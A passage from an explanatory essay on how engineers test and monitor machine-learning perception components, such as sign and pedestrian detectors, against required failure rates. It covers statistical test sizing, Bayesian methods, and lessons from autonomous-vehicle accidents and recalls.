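The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Hawkins co-wrote the crossing study, AMLAS, the lane study and the review of gaps, and Borg co-wrote the SMIRK safety case and the interview study. Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, and finished the interviews two years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Engineers in other countries, or in aviation and medicine, may work differently.

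Publishing their reasoning also makes these teams look worse than companies that publish nothing. Readers can find the mistake in the 50-metre figure only because Gauerhof and colleagues published their assumptions. A manufacturer could publish the same kind of reasoning without revealing its model or training data, and regulators could require this for at least the most dangerous errors.

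## Testing and accident records: can a derived figure be checked?

Readers can check a published derivation for mistakes, but only evidence from the finished component can show whether it meets the required accuracy. That evidence comes from tests before release, and afterwards also from records of how the component performs in use, including the accidents it contributes to.

### Counting trials without a failure

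Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need so many passes that a component with a rate of p would manage them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ about 3 ÷ p

Checking the sign detector's budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 therefore takes about 15,000 signs without a miss. For a motorway limit of 5 severe misses per million hours, the same reasoning gives 600,000 hours without a severe miss, or 60 million kilometres at 100 km/h. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need 600 days, and someone would have to find out independently what the cars had missed.

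If the component misses one sign, the engineers can still support the claim, but they need to test about 23,700 signs in total. If it misses two, they need about 31,500.

A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses signs at the limit of 2 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 15,000 signs without a miss, and one that misses half as many has a 22% chance. To have a 90% chance, it can miss no more than about 1 sign in 140,000, a rate 28 times lower than the limit.

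### Images of the same sign

Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 test images. That sounds like more than enough to cover 15,000 signs, but the calculation is for the miss rate per image. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

number of samples ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured rate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the required miss rate of 10% and the 12.4% that would use up the budget, and δ to 1 in 1,000. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more images than most cases need. With the normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, about 6,800 images would be enough to measure a miss rate near 10%.

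Both numbers assume independent images. If the 26,393 images came in sequences of 12, they would show only about 2,200 signs, and errors on the same sign are correlated. Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample contains with this formula:

effective number = number of images ÷ [1 + (images per sign − 1) × correlation]

If the correlation between errors on images of the same sign is 0.5, the 26,393 images provide as much evidence as about 4,100 independent images, and if it is 1, as much as 2,200. Even if the component confirmed all 2,200 signs, the engineers could claim only that it misses fewer than about 14 in 10,000, which is seven times the budget.

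Driving past the same signs many times causes a similar problem. A test with 15,000 passes of 20 signs would cover many kinds of light and weather, but only 20 positions and backgrounds.

### Testing on the right mix of inputs

The test inputs must also resemble those in use. Software engineers describe that use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible input. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 10% at night. If half the people in the test set appear by day and half at night, its miss rate is 5.5%. If 90% of the people it encounters in use appear by day, its miss rate there is 1.9%.

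Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that developers often balance their data deliberately, so that the model performs well on every kind of input. The average error on such data is then a poor estimate of the error rate in use. Their own method for classifiers has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
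2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
3. Try random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

In the paper's main example, a model classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises it to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its errors where points are most common.

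Yet the same model got 1.8% of its test points wrong. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, so 1.8% is also an estimate of the error rate in use, and it is almost four times as high. One possible reason is that the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct in cells with no labelled data, so a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as error-free. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it performs very badly. Such regions produce the persistent errors that matter most for a failure budget.

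The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The paper gives an upper confidence limit of 0.490%, which matches adding 1.96 times the printed variance to the estimate. Its formula uses the standard deviation instead, which would give a limit of about 0.9%.

Images have far too many possible cells for developers to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test a random selection of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot. The approach helps developers find which errors are frequent in practice, but they still need labelled data from real use to check the total.

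### Evidence from before the test

The 3 ÷ p calculation uses no evidence about the component from before the test. Engineers usually have some by then, such as simulations, checks of a simpler backup system, or experience with similar products. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail.

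Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only how confident they are that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal g. Among all the probability distributions that fit this statement, the method picks the one least favourable to their claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

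confidence = q × (1 − g)^n ÷ [q × (1 − g)^n + (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n]

Here q is the confidence, before the test, that the system meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than US drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The goal is a rate 100 times lower than that.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
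|---|---|
| Not used (3 ÷ p) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Under the same formula, the sign test needs about 3,800 signs without a miss, instead of 15,000, if the engineers are 90% confident that the component misses at most 2 signs in a million.

The required mileage depends heavily on q. At 90% the car needs 69 million miles, and at 95% it needs none, because q already meets the required confidence. A regulator should therefore examine the evidence for q at least as carefully as the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from backup systems that do not use machine learning, since engineers can check those by conventional methods. A driver-assistance system that depends entirely on one neural network lacks this source of evidence.

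The method also requires many more miles than the standard analysis once failures occur. After 43 deaths, supporting a rate of 8.72 deaths per billion miles takes 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the standard analysis. No amount of testing can support a rate lower than the original goal, because the engineers gave no reason to believe in one.

### When a perfect record is suspicious

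A long run of passes may mean the component is good or the test was too easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the cautious Bayesian method to cases where engineers doubt that their trials are independent. They find that more passes can eventually reduce confidence.

In a simplified example, the engineers are 90% confident before testing that the sign detector misses only 2 signs in a million. They see a 5% chance that it is unacceptable and the test would reveal this, and a 5% chance that it is unacceptable but the test is too easy to show it. Enough passes let them rule out the first possibility but not the second, so their confidence approaches 90 ÷ (90 + 5), or 94.7%, just short of the 95% they need.

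If the test continues to a million signs without a miss, confidence falls to 71%. A detector that misses 2 signs in a million has only a 14% chance of a perfect record, while an easy test produces one every time. A few isolated misses would be reassuring in this respect, because they would show that the test can reveal failures.

This is a worst-case analysis, and few teams will test long enough to see the decline. The 94.7% ceiling matters more in practice. Engineers can raise it only with evidence about the test itself, for example by including signs they know are hard to see and checking that weaker detectors miss them.

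### Rates too low to test

For the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, 3 ÷ p gives three billion hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to accumulate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. They also reject extrapolating from the decline in failures as developers fix bugs.

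Their conclusion also covers systems that run several separately written programs in case one fails. For example, if the two sign detectors from the section on failure budgets fail independently, each is allowed to miss up to 1.4% of signs, and about 210 signs without a miss are enough to check each one. But those tests do not show that the detectors fail independently. Engineers again need 15,000 signs to check directly that both detectors miss the same sign no more than twice in 10,000.

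In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence too. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that the discussions began with requirements of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical systems. Prior evidence does not solve the problem at this level. Even with 90% confidence in a goal 100 times better, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 755 million hours, or 86 years for the thousand aircraft.

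Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ignoring the number in such cases may mean missing a chance to reduce risk. The sign detector supports this view. Its accuracy requirement is modest because pilots also look for the signs, so testing it on 15,000 signs is expensive but possible. If nobody can test a requirement, that is a good reason to change the design, for example by adding a backup that works differently, until the learned component's allowed failure rate is high enough to check.

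Evidence can also be collected gradually. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as its record of safe operation grows. This limits early harm, but people near the first vehicles still face a risk that nobody has measured yet.

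### Errors behind real accidents

Accident investigations can show whether a requirement limited the right errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because the software was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

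The car recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid needless braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 metres per second squared without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

A stricter limit on missed objects would have changed nothing, because the car did detect her. A limit on how long an object may go without a stable class, like the one Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalized, would have addressed part of the problem. The delay was a decision about how the car should respond, and no accuracy figure for the detector could have compensated for it.

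In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise explained that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, and that the car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact.

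Better detection of pedestrians ahead would not have corrected that mistake. The car needed a requirement specifying what information it must have before moving again after a collision, or a simple rule to stay stopped. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%. Showing that the rate was below one in 10 million miles would have taken 30 million miles without such a crash.

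Some recent recalls relate more closely to accuracy. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. If the software failed to detect the barriers, a limit on missed detections could have helped, but only if it applied to thin barriers separately, because such rare objects would barely affect the overall detection rate.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate, the car stopped at first and then drove around the bus. Avoiding this evidently required the car to determine that it must keep waiting, as well as to detect the bus. Austin's school district reported more violations after Waymo updated the software, so a fix needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

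NHTSA opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph (27 to less than 10 km/h) before the impact. A camera cannot see a child who is completely hidden, so higher recall would help only once the child comes into view. A lower speed near the school would have given the car more time.

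These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Investigators study errors that caused harm or nearly did, and they rarely know how often the same error had no consequence. The cases therefore cannot provide a miss rate. They are more useful for finding dangerous errors that the requirements left out.

### A new version or a new city

A test result applies to one version of the software under one mix of conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if the developers performed them on the same version. Retraining can introduce new persistent errors even if the average miss rate falls.

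Conditions can change in several ways while the software stays the same. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes new kinds of object, such as a dog shown to a model with no category for dogs, from familiar objects that look different. A detector trained in summer may be less reliable at detecting people in winter clothes. Fog, darkness or a faulty camera can degrade every image, and someone may alter an object to deceive the model.

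Starting again after every change would waste useful evidence, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it a company can keep. Suppose its cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the company is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles there. If it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city.

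This seemingly paradoxical result arises because the company has different evidence for the two cities. It had 90% confidence in an ambitious goal for the first city. Its only evidence for the second is a comparison with the first, and 80% confidence in that comparison leaves a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software in the same city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. If 200 summer situations have already been tested, adding the thousand winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from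 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving beyond that adds little.

An exchange rate of about eight to one is low for a change that should make driving easier. The rate is low because the method is cautious, and the 90% is a judgement that another assessor could dispute. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates for later work, although developers may update the software far more often than the seasons change.

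### Monitoring in use

Developers can watch for a change in conditions without knowing whether each answer is right. In the earlier example, the detector missed 1% of people by day and 10% at night. If night-time encounters rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the expected miss rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%. Developers only need to count how often each condition occurs to recalculate the average. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously estimating the operational profile in this way and adding a check for sudden changes.

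This works only if the miss rates within each condition stay the same. To check those rates, developers must find objects that the component failed to report. A later image may show a pedestrian whom the detector missed a second earlier, or a second sensor may record an object that the camera missed.

Interventions are harder to judge. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use data from just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the result depends on how the engineers model the other road users.

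Logs should record misses and false alarms separately. Under one set of cautious assumptions, a single failure of known type reduces an assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log does not give the type, a finite number of successes can restore confidence, so the less detailed log supports a more optimistic conclusion about the same component. The drop to zero comes from the extreme assumption that a good system might almost never fail in that way, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Even then, a log that mixes misses and false alarms can't be used to check a requirement that limits each separately.

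Even with good logs, small changes in a component's miss rate take a long time to detect. Suppose an airline fleet raises an alarm if its sign detectors miss seven or more signs in 15,000. A component exactly at its budget would average three misses and trigger the alarm about 3% of the time. If an update made it miss five times as many signs, the alarm would almost certainly go off. If the update only doubled the misses, the alarm would have a 39% chance of going off, and the airline might need several more rounds of 15,000 signs to notice.

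A monitor inside the vehicle can respond sooner because it checks each situation as it arises. Many of these monitors look for images unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should instead test how well a monitor detects the model's wrong answers, since an unusual image may be harmless and the model can be wrong about an ordinary one.

Engineers would derive the monitor from a safety objective, as they do for the component itself. For a factory robot that must not hit anyone, the monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle in a laser scan. Deriving a monitor is harder for a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for moving vehicles, because a simple laser signal does not distinguish them. Stopping for everything would make the car almost unusable. A camera would need another learned component to tell them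 apart, and engineers would also have to derive and test that component's error rate.
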